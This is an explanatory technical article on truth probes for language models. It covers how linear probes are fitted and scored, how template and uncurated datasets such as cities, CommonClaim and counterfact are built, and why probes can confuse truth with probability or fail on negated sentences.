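# Template datasets and uncurated open-domain statements as tests of truth probes in language models

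## What a truth probe is and how it is scored

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts whether the statement the model is processing is true. The language model itself is not retrained. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the technique to Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the activations of image-recognition networks, and then to Azaria and Mitchell, who in 2023 did something similar with language models and statements of fact. Language models output falsehoods, sometimes when there is reason to think the correct answer was available to them, and a reliable probe would offer a check that does not depend on the model's output.

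Researchers train most truth probes on sentences that share one pattern, such as "The city of X is in Y". They disagree about whether these probes still work on text that follows no pattern, partly because they interpret the same kind of score differently.

### From a sentence to a vector

One dataset in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) includes the true statement "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" and the false statement "The city of Baghdad is in China".

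The model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds to every token's vector. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. In LLaMA3-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion parameters, an activation has 4,096 numbers. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) uses activations from layer 12 of this model, because the activations of true and false statements are furthest apart there relative to the spread within each group.

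A probe needs to read a token near the end of the statement, because the model processes text from left to right and the activation over "Sevastopol" cannot contain anything about "Ukraine". Marks and Tegmark chose the full stop on the basis of an experiment. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced its activations, one position and one layer at a time, with those from an otherwise identical prompt about Toronto. Then they measured how far each swap pushed the model towards answering TRUE. Swaps had an effect over the city's name, over the statement's last word and full stop, and at the very end of the prompt, just before the model answers. Because the full stop comes after the whole statement, they took it as the likely location of a representation of truth.

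Another advantage of using the full stop is that activations over the last word sometimes cluster by the word itself, so that all the sentences ending in "China" group together whether they are true or false. Using the full stop is still only a convention. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the same experiment picked out the full stop for sentences about cities but not for sentences about Spanish vocabulary.

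The researcher runs the Sevastopol sentence through the model, saves one vector and labels it "true". They do the same for the other sentences in the dataset, about 1,500 in the version that Bürger and colleagues use. They then fit the probe on a random 80% of the labelled vectors and test it on the remaining 20%.

Scoring a probe on held-out statements is essential. With 4,096 numbers per statement and about 1,200 training statements, some direction almost always separates the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on medical statements with shuffled labels, and these probes did no better than guessing on new statements.

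### Two ways to fit the probe

Nearly all the probes in this literature are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by its own weight, adds up the results, and classifies the statement as true if the total exceeds a threshold. The weights form a vector, which defines a direction in activation space. If true and false statements separate along that direction, researchers call it a truth direction.

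Logistic regression finds the weights by repeated adjustment. It converts each total into a probability between 0 and 1, compares the probabilities with the labels, and changes the weights and the threshold to raise the probability for true statements and lower it for false ones. It stops when further changes no longer improve the fit. Anything in the training activations that helps distinguish the labels can affect the weights.

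The mass-mean probe needs no such search. Write μ⁺ for the average activation of the true training statements and μ⁻ for the average of the false ones. The direction is the difference between them:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The score of a new activation x is θ · x, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Marks and Tegmark centre their data by subtracting the overall mean, then call a statement true if its score is above zero.

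This simple score is also affected by a feature unrelated to truth if activations vary with that feature and its direction is not at right angles to θ. Marks and Tegmark correct for this with the score θ · Σ⁻¹x. The covariance matrix Σ describes how the entries of the activation vary together after each group's mean is subtracted. They use the corrected score only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, and the simple score otherwise, because a covariance measured on sentences about cities may not hold for other kinds of sentences. They also prove that logistic regression finds the corrected direction Σ⁻¹θ, given unlimited data and normally distributed true and false groups with the same covariance.

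In an invented example with two numbers per activation, the true mean is (1, 0) and the false mean is (−1, 0). Their difference, θ, is (2, 0), so the plain probe doubles the first number. But within each group, the two numbers tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix has rows (4, 3) and (3, 2.5), which makes the corrected direction (5, −6).

| Activation | Label | Plain score | Corrected score |
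|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | true | 6 | 9 |
| (−1, −1) | true | −2 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | false | 2 | −7 |
| (−3, −2) | false | −6 | −3 |

The plain probe puts two of the four statements on the wrong side of zero, while the corrected probe gets all four right. Logistic regression with no limit on the size of its weights also gets all four right, but it tends towards another direction, (1, −1), with its threshold at −0.5. The same labelled data can therefore yield several "truth directions", which may classify new statements differently.

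### Accuracy, AUROC and the threshold

Accuracy is the share of statements that land on the correct side of the threshold. In a dataset with equal numbers of true and false statements, guessing gives 50%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so it depends on the order of the scores and not on the threshold. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. In the table, the plain scores are 6 and −2 for the true statements and 2 and −6 for the false ones. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true–false pairs, so AUROC is 0.75, although accuracy is 50%.

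Accuracy and AUROC can differ by much more. Suppose a second dataset produces the same four activations, except that its wording shifts each one by (2, 0). The corrected scores all rise by 10, to 19, 11, 3 and 7, so the probe classifies every statement as true. Its accuracy drops to 50%, but its AUROC is still 1.

A probe's direction can carry over to a new topic even when its threshold does not. Bürger and colleagues trained a probe on other topics and tested it on the sentences about cities. It got about 200 of them wrong, all false statements that it classified as true, although true and false statements separated perfectly along its direction (AUROC 1.0). Mishra and colleagues found larger shifts when they rewrote the same medical questions in different styles. For Llama-3-8B, the best threshold on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for a patient's plain wording, 1.00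 for clinical notes and 0.04 for internet slang, so a threshold tuned on the textbook version would have been close to useless on the slang. AUROC also fell, from 0.81 on textbook prose to between 0.68 and 0.73 on the other styles.

The right measure depends on what the probe is for. Flagging individual false statements as they appear requires a threshold that works, so AUROC is too lenient, because it doesn't depend on a threshold. For testing whether a model has a truth direction at all, accuracy is too strict, because an offset unrelated to the direction lowers it. Centring partly solves the problem. In the invented example, subtracting the second dataset's own mean would undo the shift completely. But computing that mean requires a batch of statements from the new source, and zero is a sensible threshold only if the batch has roughly equal numbers of true and false statements. Researchers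 can arrange that balance in a test set, but a stream of ordinary text may not have it.

### Transfer tests, in-domain probes and interventions

A transfer test trains a probe on one dataset and scores it, unchanged, on another, to measure whether what the probe learned from the first dataset also works on the second. An in-domain probe is trained on part of the target dataset and scored on the rest, which measures how well any probe of that kind can do on that dataset. Marks and Tegmark include logistic regression fitted to the test dataset itself as an in-domain reference point beside their transfer results.

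A probe's score on the type of data it was trained on and its score on new types need to be read together. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes to detect several types of lie and reports an average AUROC of 0.99 on the type a probe was trained on and 0.67 on new types. Together, these scores suggest that the activations contain information about each type of lie, but that a direction fitted to one type is a poor guide to the others. With only the 0.99, lie detection would look solved, and with only the 0.67, a reader might conclude that the activations contain little information about lying. If the in-domain score had also been 0.67, the weak transfer would have been much weaker evidence against the probe.

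A high in-domain score may come from some feature of the dataset that happens to correlate with truth. A low score is weak evidence that the information is missing. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the consensus among probing researchers is that a low score shows only that a linear classifier could not extract the property at the chosen point in the model.

Classification accuracy cannot establish whether the model uses the direction that the probe found. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this disconnect between probe and model a main limitation of the method, since the model's training ends before the probe's begins. In the synthetic experiments of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), a probe could recover a property well above chance even when that property was random noise, irrelevant to the model's task.

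To test whether a model uses a probe's direction, researchers change the activations along that direction and check whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark showed the model two labelled examples, then a statement such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", and asked it to continue with TRUE or FALSE. While the model processed a false statement, they added the probe's direction to the relevant activations, scaled to the shift needed to move the average activation for false training statements to the average for true ones. They scored the effect from 0 to 1, where 0 means no change in the answer and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones.

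When the probes were trained on affirmative and negated sentences about cities, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.33 in LLaMA-2-13B and the mass-mean direction scored 0.85. The two directions classified the Spanish sentences with about equal accuracy, so accuracy did not predict this difference. Conversely, a mass-mean direction fitted to probable and improbable text, with no truth labels, scored 0.70 even though it classified truth poorly across the datasets as a whole.

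### True, learned and said

"Truth" in this literature can refer to a fact about the world, to what a model has learned, or to what it will say. These can differ, as they may for a statement about Sevastopol that the dataset labels as true. Russia has controlled the city since 2014 and claims it, but most governments regard it as Ukrainian, and a model trained on text from many sources may have learned both versions. The model's answer can also depend on how the question is worded.

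The labels in these datasets record whether each statement is true, as far as the compilers could establish, not whether a particular model has learned it. If a model never learned where a small town is, its activations may contain nothing for a probe to detect, but the resulting mistake still counts against the probe. Marks and Tegmark tried to avoid this problem in their main datasets by using only statements that their models were very likely to understand. They acknowledge that such statements are also uncontroversial and widely believed, so a probe that tracked common belief would score just as well on them.

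The gap between what a model has learned and what it outputs can be wide. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested a model with 0.6 billion parameters on whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered YES every time and was right on exactly 50%, because half of the conclusions did follow. A linear probe on its activations reached an AUROC of 0.96. The property here was logical validity, not factual truth, but the procedure was the same. *Inside-Out* (2025) calls such a gap "hidden knowledge" and defines it as occurring when some function of the model's internals ranks answers more accurately than any function of its outputs.

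Much of what the probe appeared to uncover was already available in the model's outputs, so Villuri and colleagues think "hidden" is mostly the wrong word for what they saw. The difference between the model's output scores for YES and NO ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, and moving a single badly placed threshold raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%.

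## How the two kinds of dataset are made

A template dataset is a set of true and false statements that researchers make by filling the slots of a fixed sentence pattern. Marks and Tegmark call their own template datasets "curated" and contrast them with "uncurated" datasets, which contain more varied statements that they adapted from earlier work without checking each one for clarity. Two of their three uncurated datasets also came from templates, so the labels don't separate template sentences from free text.

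### Statements from tables

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, needed clearly labeled statements about facts that would have appeared in a language model's training data. They also needed several separate topics, because they planned to train a probe on some topics and test it on another. They couldn't find such a dataset, so they made one. Their True-False dataset has 6,084 statements about cities (1,458), inventions (876), chemical elements (930), animals (1,008), companies (1,200) and scientific facts (612).

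The statements for every topic except scientific facts were made from tables. In the table of elements, the row for hydrogen lists its atomic number, symbol, standard state and a few other properties. A true statement combines the element's name with one entry from its row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". A false statement replaces that entry with the entry for the same property from a randomly chosen row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". If the two entries were identical, another row was chosen.

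This method takes little work, and it stops a probe from relying on single words. The number 34 is correct for selenium and wrong for hydrogen, so the number alone is little help in predicting the label. But the statements vary in quality and difficulty. Some are clumsy, such as "The llama has a diet of herbivore". Some of the false ones are absurd, such as one that gives the whale "a long, tubular snout, large ears" and the ability to dig up termites, presumably from the aardvark's entry. Others take some knowledge of chemistry to reject, such as "Indium is in the Lanthanide group". The labels are also reliable only if each property has one correct value. If the table describes two banks in different words, swapping their descriptions could produce a true statement that is labeled false.

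Azaria and Mitchell produced the scientific facts by asking ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. For example, "The sky is often cloudy when it's going to rain" became "The sky is often clear when it's going to rain". Two people checked the results, and Azaria and Mitchell removed 48 facts that at least one checker questioned. These statements are a small part of the dataset and, unlike its template statements, follow no fixed pattern.

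Azaria and Mitchell trained their probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each topic. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes the aim as making the probe independent of specific topics. For most topics, though, the test sentences are still built like the training sentences, from a name, a linking phrase and a table entry.

### Why Marks and Tegmark wanted simpler statements

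Marks and Tegmark considered the True-False statements confusing. They wanted to know whether a model has a single representation of truth that covers different topics and sentence structures, not how well it judges difficult claims. Difficult statements make it hard to test for such a representation, because a mistake may only mean that the model never learned the fact.

They therefore used "truth" to mean only whether a factual statement is correct. This excludes correct answers to questions, insincere opinions such as "I like that plan", and following an instruction to give a wrong answer. They chose statements that were simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous.

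They also gave each dataset one topic and one sentence pattern, and put the variety between datasets. A researcher can then change one thing at a time. If a probe trained on sentences about cities fails on the same sentences with "not" added, the failure has to do with negation, because nothing else has changed. With a mixed dataset, it would be much harder to find the cause. (They added a control set of non-factual text, called likely, to separate truth from probability.)

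### Cities, Spanish words and numbers

The cities dataset uses the pattern "The city of [city] is in [country]". Marks and Tegmark took cities with more than 500,000 people from a world list. They dropped city-states, cities that shared a name with another city on the list, and cities in countries that weren't on a list of widely recognised ones. These filters removed most of the obscure and ambiguous cases but left in Sevastopol, whose status is disputed.

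Each city appears in one true and one false statement. Marks and Tegmark chose the false country by sampling countries according to how often they appear in the true statements. To see why, suppose a list has 100 cities, with 20 in China and two in each of 40 other countries. If every wrong country were equally likely, "China" would end 20 true statements but only about two false ones. A probe could learn to label every statement ending in "China" as true and be right about 91% of the time on those statements, without any information about where the cities are.

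With sampling by frequency, about 16 of the 80 cities outside China get "China" as their false country. Of the roughly 36 sentences ending in "China", 20 are then true, or about 55%. A slight cue remains because a Chinese city can never have China as its false country.

The sp_en_trans dataset pairs common Spanish words with English ones, as in "The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'". Half of the words have their correct translation, and half have a random English word from the rest of the dataset. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the statements by hand and deleted words with several reasonable translations. This is the most careful check in the collection, and it was feasible because the dataset is small (its negated version has 354 statements). The random translations are often far from the correct meaning, so a model can reject them with only a rough idea of what the Spanish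 word means.

The larger_than dataset has statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and smaller_than has the same kind of statement with "smaller" in place of "larger". The numbers run from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten, which leaves 45 numbers. Each is compared with the 44 others, so each dataset has 45 × 44 = 1,980 statements. Exactly half are true, because every pair appears in both orders.

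Marks and Tegmark left small numbers out of larger_than because differences in size would otherwise have dominated their plots of the activations. They found that LLaMA-13B represents the sizes of numbers on an uneven scale, with one and ten considerably further apart than fifty and sixty. Because the range is narrow, a high score on larger_than is evidence about a limited set of comparisons, not about arithmetic in general.

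### "Not", "and" and "or"

Marks and Tegmark made negated datasets by adding "not" to the cities pattern and changing "means" to "does not mean" in the Spanish one. Negation reverses each label, so "The city of Baghdad is not in China" is true.

They also joined statements about cities with the pattern "It is the case both that [statement 1] and that [statement 2]". If each part is true with probability p, independently of the other, the whole is true with probability p². With p = 1/2, only a quarter of the joined statements would be true, and a probe that always answered "false" would be right 75% of the time. To get equal numbers of true and false statements, they needed

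p² = 1/2, so p = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707.

An "or" statement is false only when both parts are false. If each part is true with probability q, the statement is false with probability (1 − q)². Setting this to 1/2 gives q = 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.293. Each of the two datasets has 1,500 statements.

Because the two parts are sampled independently, knowing whether one is true doesn't help predict whether the other is. Some easier ways to balance such a dataset lack this property, such as giving half of the "and" statements two true parts and the other half one true and one false part. Even with independent sampling, though, knowing whether one part is true helps predict whether the whole statement is true. In 100 "and" statements, about 50 have two true parts, 29 have a false first part, and 21 have a true first part and a false second part. A probe that detects only whether the first part is true would classify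 about 79 of them correctly, so 79% is a more informative baseline here than 50%.

Bürger and colleagues extended this approach to 36 datasets. They took cities and sp_en_trans from Marks and Tegmark and four topics from True-False: element symbols, animal classes, inventors and scientific facts. Each of the six topics has an affirmative, a negated, an "and" and an "or" version. The other 12 datasets are German versions of the first 50 affirmative statements on each topic and their negations, translated with the machine translator DeepL. They describe all their affirmative sets except the scientific facts as simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous.

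### What "uncurated" covers

Marks and Tegmark used three uncurated datasets, which otherwise have little in common, to check whether their results extended to other factual statements. They warn that some of the statements in these datasets are ambiguous, malformed, controversial or hard to understand.

The companies dataset consists of the 1,200 statements about companies in True-False. Azaria and Mitchell made them from a Forbes list of large companies, using the same random swaps as for elements and animals. Marks and Tegmark give "ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg" as a true example and "Exxon Mobil engages in the provision of banking and financial services" as a false one. The statements are template sentences on a single topic. Bürger and colleagues use other True-False topics as controlled datasets, though other work treats statements from the same source as uncurated.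 A good score on companies shows that a probe works on a new topic and a few new sentence patterns, which is a much weaker result than working on free text.

#### CommonClaim

The common_claim dataset is much closer to free text. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) made it for *Explore, Establish, Exploit* to help them find prompts that would lead a language model to produce falsehoods, rather than to study probes. The labelled examples were used to train a classifier that would guide the search. They collected 20,000 statements from text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, using prompts such as "A weird fact:" and "A counterintuitive fact:".

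Casper and colleagues used a classifier to remove the 15% of sentences in the output that looked least like factual claims. They also dropped sentences with pronouns or numbers, sentences of fewer than four words, and anything that didn't begin with a capital letter and end with a full stop. To keep the remaining statements diverse, they grouped similar ones and sampled evenly from the groups. The statements have no common topic or pattern, but they are isolated, complete sentences, unlike most of what a model writes in a conversation.

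Two paid workers labelled each statement "true", "false" or "neither". The instructions defined "true" as what a typical adult would find accurate. "Neither" covered opinions, vague statements and facts that are not common knowledge, such as "The world's smallest mammal is the bumblebee bat". The instructions also advised workers to choose "false" for any statement that "sounds simply absurd", because it probably is absurd.

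This is a serious problem for a test of truth probes. Casper and colleagues asked GPT-3 for weird and counterintuitive facts, then told workers to treat absurdity as a sign of falsehood, so a surprising truth could easily get the wrong label. Like Marks and Tegmark's simple statements, CommonClaim cannot separate a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks common belief, because its labels record common belief by design. Labeling statements this way was reasonable for Casper and colleagues, who wanted to elicit obvious falsehoods.

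The two workers who labelled each statement agreed on 60.5% of the statements. For 27.7%, one chose "true" or "false" and the other chose "neither", and for 11.7%, one chose "true" and the other "false". Marks and Tegmark kept only the statements that both workers had labelled true or both had labelled false, then removed some true ones to balance the labels. This left 4,450 statements, a little over a fifth of the original set.

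Two people can agree on the label for a statement that is still unclear. Marks and Tegmark give the example "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", labeled "true", which is correct in botany but wrong in everyday cooking terms. Another example, "Contrary to popular belief, the platypuses are not venomous", is labeled "false", but only male platypuses are venomous, and there is probably no popular belief on the matter. One of Casper and colleagues' own examples, "Opera was once magical entertainment for the elegant elite", counts as true, although it is partly a matter of taste. When a probe disagrees with one of these labels, it is hard to tell whether the probe or the label is wrong.

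#### CounterFact

The counterfact dataset is the largest of the three, with 31,960 statements. It comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, in which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested whether they could change a single fact stored in a model. For example, they edited a model to describe Pierre Curie, a physicist, as working in medicine. For these tests, they needed many facts, each with a false alternative.

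Meng and colleagues took their facts from ParaRel, an earlier collection in which each fact has a subject, a relation and an object. For instance, the relation "plays sport professionally" links LeBron James to basketball. ParaRel has several hand-written templates for each relation, such as "[subject] plays the sport of", and Meng and colleagues sampled from these. To make the false version, they replaced the object with another that appears in ParaRel with the same relation, such as a different sport. The original dataset has 21,919 records, with an average of 645 per relation, which implies about 34 relations.

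Counterfact is also a template dataset, but it is more varied than cities because it covers many topics and facts of the same kind can be worded differently. Marks and Tegmark kept the statements that form complete sentences, added a full stop, and included a true and a false version of each. Their examples are "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish" (true) and "The official religion of Malacca sultanate is Christianity" (false).

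Its false statements are more plausible than the false Spanish translations. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in 22% of cases before any editing. Some statements labeled false may also be true. Rudbeck, a seventeenth-century scholar, wrote in Latin as well as Swedish, so the label would have been wrong if "Latin" had been drawn as his false language. Drawing the replacement from the same relation does not prevent this.

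### A million statements from 37 templates

Researchers still use templates, both for clarity and to get more labels. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) made a template dataset called Truth so that they had enough labels to measure how a probe's error falls as the number of training examples rises from 32 to a million. On many public safety datasets, probes were either nearly perfect after 32 examples or still improving when the examples ran out.

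One template dataset is built from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts from the Wikidata database, with one template for each of 37 relations. The template "[subject] served in [object]" produces the true statement "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and a false version that ends in "United States Marine Corps". The false object is always the correct object for some other subject. The dataset contains 1,151,844 statements, none of them written or labelled by a language model.

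Wu and Wei tried to avoid the problem with Rudbeck's languages by choosing relations in which nearly every subject has just one correct object. They point out that otherwise, swapping the object is not certain to make a statement false. They also removed facts in which the subject and object share a word, since the overlap would reveal the answer. All the statements for a relation go into either the training data or the test data, so the probe is always tested on new relations and new templates.

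Marks and Tegmark's cities dataset keeps only large cities so that the model is likely to know the answers, whereas Wu and Wei sampled subjects across different levels of fame so that familiar names would not dominate. An error on Wu and Wei's statements can therefore reflect either a poor probe or a fact the model never learned. Including less familiar subjects suits a study of how probe error changes with model size, but it makes the dataset less useful for testing whether a truth direction exists.

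Even here, the labels and wording are imperfect. The test set includes "Katheryn Elizabeth Hudson is married to Russell Edward Brand" as a true statement, although Hudson, the singer Katy Perry, and Brand divorced in 2012. In another pair, the probe must choose between "Angelo" and "Gen'ichi" as the given name of Genichi Kawakami, whose full name gives away the answer. A classifier given only the text of single statements reached an AUROC of 0.85 on given names, but Wu and Wei kept those statements.

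### The datasets side by side

The entries for ambiguity and plausibility in this table are rough judgements, based on each dataset's construction and its published examples.

| Dataset | Sentence variety | Topic variety | Source of labels | Ambiguity | Plausibility of false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-False, table topics | A few patterns per topic | Five topics | Reference tables | Low, some clumsy wording | Mixed, some absurd |
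| True-False, scientific facts | No fixed pattern | General science | ChatGPT, checked by two people | Some | Mixed, reversals of familiar facts |
| cities | One pattern | One topic | List of world cities | Very low | Mixed, a random wrong country |
| sp_en_trans | One pattern | One topic | Word list, checked by a Spanish speaker | Very low | Low, random words |
| larger_than | One pattern | One topic | Arithmetic | None | Depends on the gap between the numbers |
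| companies | A few patterns | One topic | Forbes list | Low to moderate | Mixed, details of another company |
| common_claim | No fixed pattern | Open | Two people's view of common knowledge | High | Often high, since GPT-3 offered them as facts |
| counterfact | Several patterns for each of about 34 relations | Broad | ParaRel facts | Moderate | Fairly high, same type of object |
| Truth (Wikidata5M) | One pattern for each of 37 relations | Broad | Wikidata facts | Low to moderate | Mixed, same type of object |

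Open-domain statements are not restricted to one topic or sentence pattern. Both counterfact and common_claim qualify, but only common_claim has no fixed set of topics or templates. It also has the least reliable labels. When a probe trained on cities does worse on common_claim, the cause could be the new wording, the new topics, the ambiguity of the statements or the switch from labels based on a reference list to labels based on popular opinion. Comparing the probe's scores on counterfact and common_claim helps only a little, because the two datasets differ in label source as well as sentence variety. An in-domain probe, trained on common_claim itself, is more useful. If it also does badly on common_claim, at least part of the difficulty comes from the statements, their labels or what the model has learned, rather than from the move away from templates.

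## What each kind of test can mistake for truth

A probe can do very well on held-out sentences about cities and much worse on common_claim. It may have learned something narrower than truth, which template datasets make easy. But even a probe that detected truth perfectly would lose accuracy on common_claim's varied statements, because some labels are wrong, the model never learned some of the facts, and the mixture of topics distorts the probe's scores.

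### Truth and probable text

Language models learn by predicting the next token, so their activations contain information about how probable a piece of text is. When a sentence comes from a simple affirmative template, the true version is usually the more probable one. Marks and Tegmark measured this overlap by correlating statements' truth labels with the log probabilities LLaMA-2-70B assigns them. A correlation of 1 would mean the two always go together, and −1 that they are exact opposites.

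| Dataset | Correlation between truth and probability |
|---|---|
| cities | 0.85 |
| sp_en_trans | 0.95 |
| neg_cities | −0.63 |
| neg_sp_en_trans | −0.89 |

The sign changes for negated sentences because adding the word "not" barely changes the model's predictions. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the sentence false.

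A probe that detected only probability would therefore look like an excellent truth probe if it were tested only on the Spanish sentences. The control set called "likely" tests for this. Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B write passages of up to 100 tokens without a prompt, and ended each one with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. One passage begins a market report on knitwear and stops after "latent demand outlook for". Such a fragment is neither true nor false, so a probe trained to distinguish the two kinds of ending can only learn probability, or something closely tied to it.

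These probes classified the Spanish sentences accurately, but did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated. So the activations do contain a probability direction, and a badly chosen test set can make it look like a truth direction. A probe that works on both affirmative and negated sentences can't be relying on probability alone, since probability would give the wrong answer on one of the two. Testing only on affirmative sentences doesn't rule this out.

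Probability is only one of the properties that a probe can mistake for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that the problem is inherent in the method. Researchers can only train a probe on statements they can label with confidence, and the true ones share other properties too. The probe might find a representation of "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online", or "true or believed by most Westerners", and any of these would fit the labels about as well as truth does. Better datasets can rule out some alternatives. For example, including negated sentences rules out "true and contains no negation". But ruling out all of them would require statements that nobody can label reliably.

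How worrying this is depends on the property. It would be strange for a model to have a prominent direction for "true and written in the style of Wikipedia". A direction for what people commonly believe is much more plausible, because it would help the model predict what people write. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are much more optimistic about truth probes, but in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* they too think their own probes likely capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts.

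They did rule out a simpler explanation, that a probe computes the answer itself from information about the words in the activations. They replaced Llama-3.1-8B's trained weights with random ones and fitted four kinds of probe to its activations for sentences about animal classes. AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four probes with the trained weights. The high score therefore depends on something the model learned, though that could still be an association between "giant anteater" and "mammal" rather than the truth of a sentence containing both.

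### Why probes fail on "not"

Negation separates these two possibilities, and Levinstein and Herrmann used it to test Azaria and Mitchell's method. They rebuilt the probes, which are small neural networks, for the 33-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. Probes trained on all the other topics classified 81–83% of the scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. They then negated some of the facts, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on the negated statements fell to 37–41%. For statements about companies, it fell from 72–77% to 43–56%.

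A probe that gets only 37% of the negated statements right must be ranking many of them backwards. About half of the statements are true, so a probe that ranked them correctly would get at least half right even with a badly placed threshold.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tried a more generous test, adding the affirmative versions of the test facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 53% and 60%, which they found surprisingly poor. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that tracks truth in the training sets but not elsewhere. The test was less generous than it looks, because only about 3% of the training statements contained a negation. The other 16,000 or so were affirmative.

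Bürger and colleagues explain the failure with a simple model of the activations. For a statement in dataset i, they write

activation ≈ μᵢ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μᵢ is the average activation for the dataset, which captures its topic and sentence pattern. The number τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vectors t_G and t_P are the same for every dataset. Bürger and colleagues find them by least squares, choosing the pair that brings the right-hand side closest to the real activations.

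The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true whatever the polarity. The sign of the polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, depends on the product τ·p, which is +1 for both "Paris is in France" (true and affirmative) and "Paris is not in France" (false and negated). With Japan in place of France, the product is −1 both times. So t_P tracks whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". Marks and Tegmark had already suggested that models might represent such a feature, which they called "close association".

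In LLaMA3-8B, t_G separates true from false statements with an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. The AUROC of t_P is close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones, which means it almost always ranks false negated statements above true ones.

#### What a probe trained on affirmative sentences finds

Suppose a researcher fits a mass-mean probe to affirmative statements, with equal numbers of true and false ones on each topic. Every p is +1 and the topic means cancel, which leaves

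θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ = 2(t_G + t_P).

A negated statement has p = −1, so its activation is μᵢ + τ(t_G − t_P). The term θ·μᵢ is the same for every statement in the dataset and doesn't affect their order. The rest of the score is

2τ(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

The cross terms cancel, so the angle between the two vectors makes no difference. True negated statements score above false ones only if t_G is longer than t_P. If the vectors are equally long, true and false negated statements score the same, and if t_P is longer, the false ones score higher. On affirmative statements, the same probe's score is 2τ|t_G + t_P|², which always gives the right order, so no test on affirmative statements can show which case applies.

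For example, an invented model might have two-dimensional activations, a topic mean of zero and t_G = (2, 0). The table shows the scores when t_P is short, (0, 1), and when it is long, (0, 3).

| Statement | τ | p | Score with t_P = (0, 1) | Score with t_P = (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | 10 | 26 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −10 | −26 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | 6 | −10 |
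| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | −6 | 10 |

With the long t_P, the probe separates the affirmative sentences by a wider margin than before, but it gets both negated sentences wrong. Someone who compared the two cases only on affirmative test sentences would pick the worse one.

If half of the training statements are negated, the t_P terms cancel and θ is 2t_G, or (4, 0). The four scores are then 8, −8, 8 and −8, whatever the model's t_P. If only 3% are negated, θ changes only slightly, from (4, 6) to about (4, 5.6), and the scores of the negated statements still have the wrong sign. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were not mass-mean probes, so the calculation applies to them only loosely, but it may explain why their extra training data helped so little.

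#### Is the probe or the model at fault?

Bao and colleagues dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's diagnosis. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of Bürger and colleagues' six topics, then tested them on negated statements about the same topic. They counted an AUROC above 0.5 as success. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. The kind of probe mattered little in the more capable models. Bao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency lies in the weaker models, which don't represent truth the same way in affirmative and negated statements.

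If random variation affects true and false statements alike, the formula implies that a mass-mean probe has an AUROC above 0.5 on negated statements exactly when t_G is longer than t_P. The results therefore suggest that t_G grows relative to t_P as models become more capable, although Bao and colleagues did not measure the lengths. If so, Levinstein and Herrmann are right that affirmative training data can't distinguish truth from association, and Bao and colleagues are right that the model determines how much damage this does. Even so, a probe with an AUROC just above 0.5 on negated statements is close to useless on them.

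The problem also occurs without the word "not". Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separate in opposite directions in the larger_than and smaller_than datasets in LLaMA-2-13B, so a probe fitted to one dataset would tend to rank the other's false statements above its true ones. In LLaMA-2-70B, the two datasets separate along a common direction.

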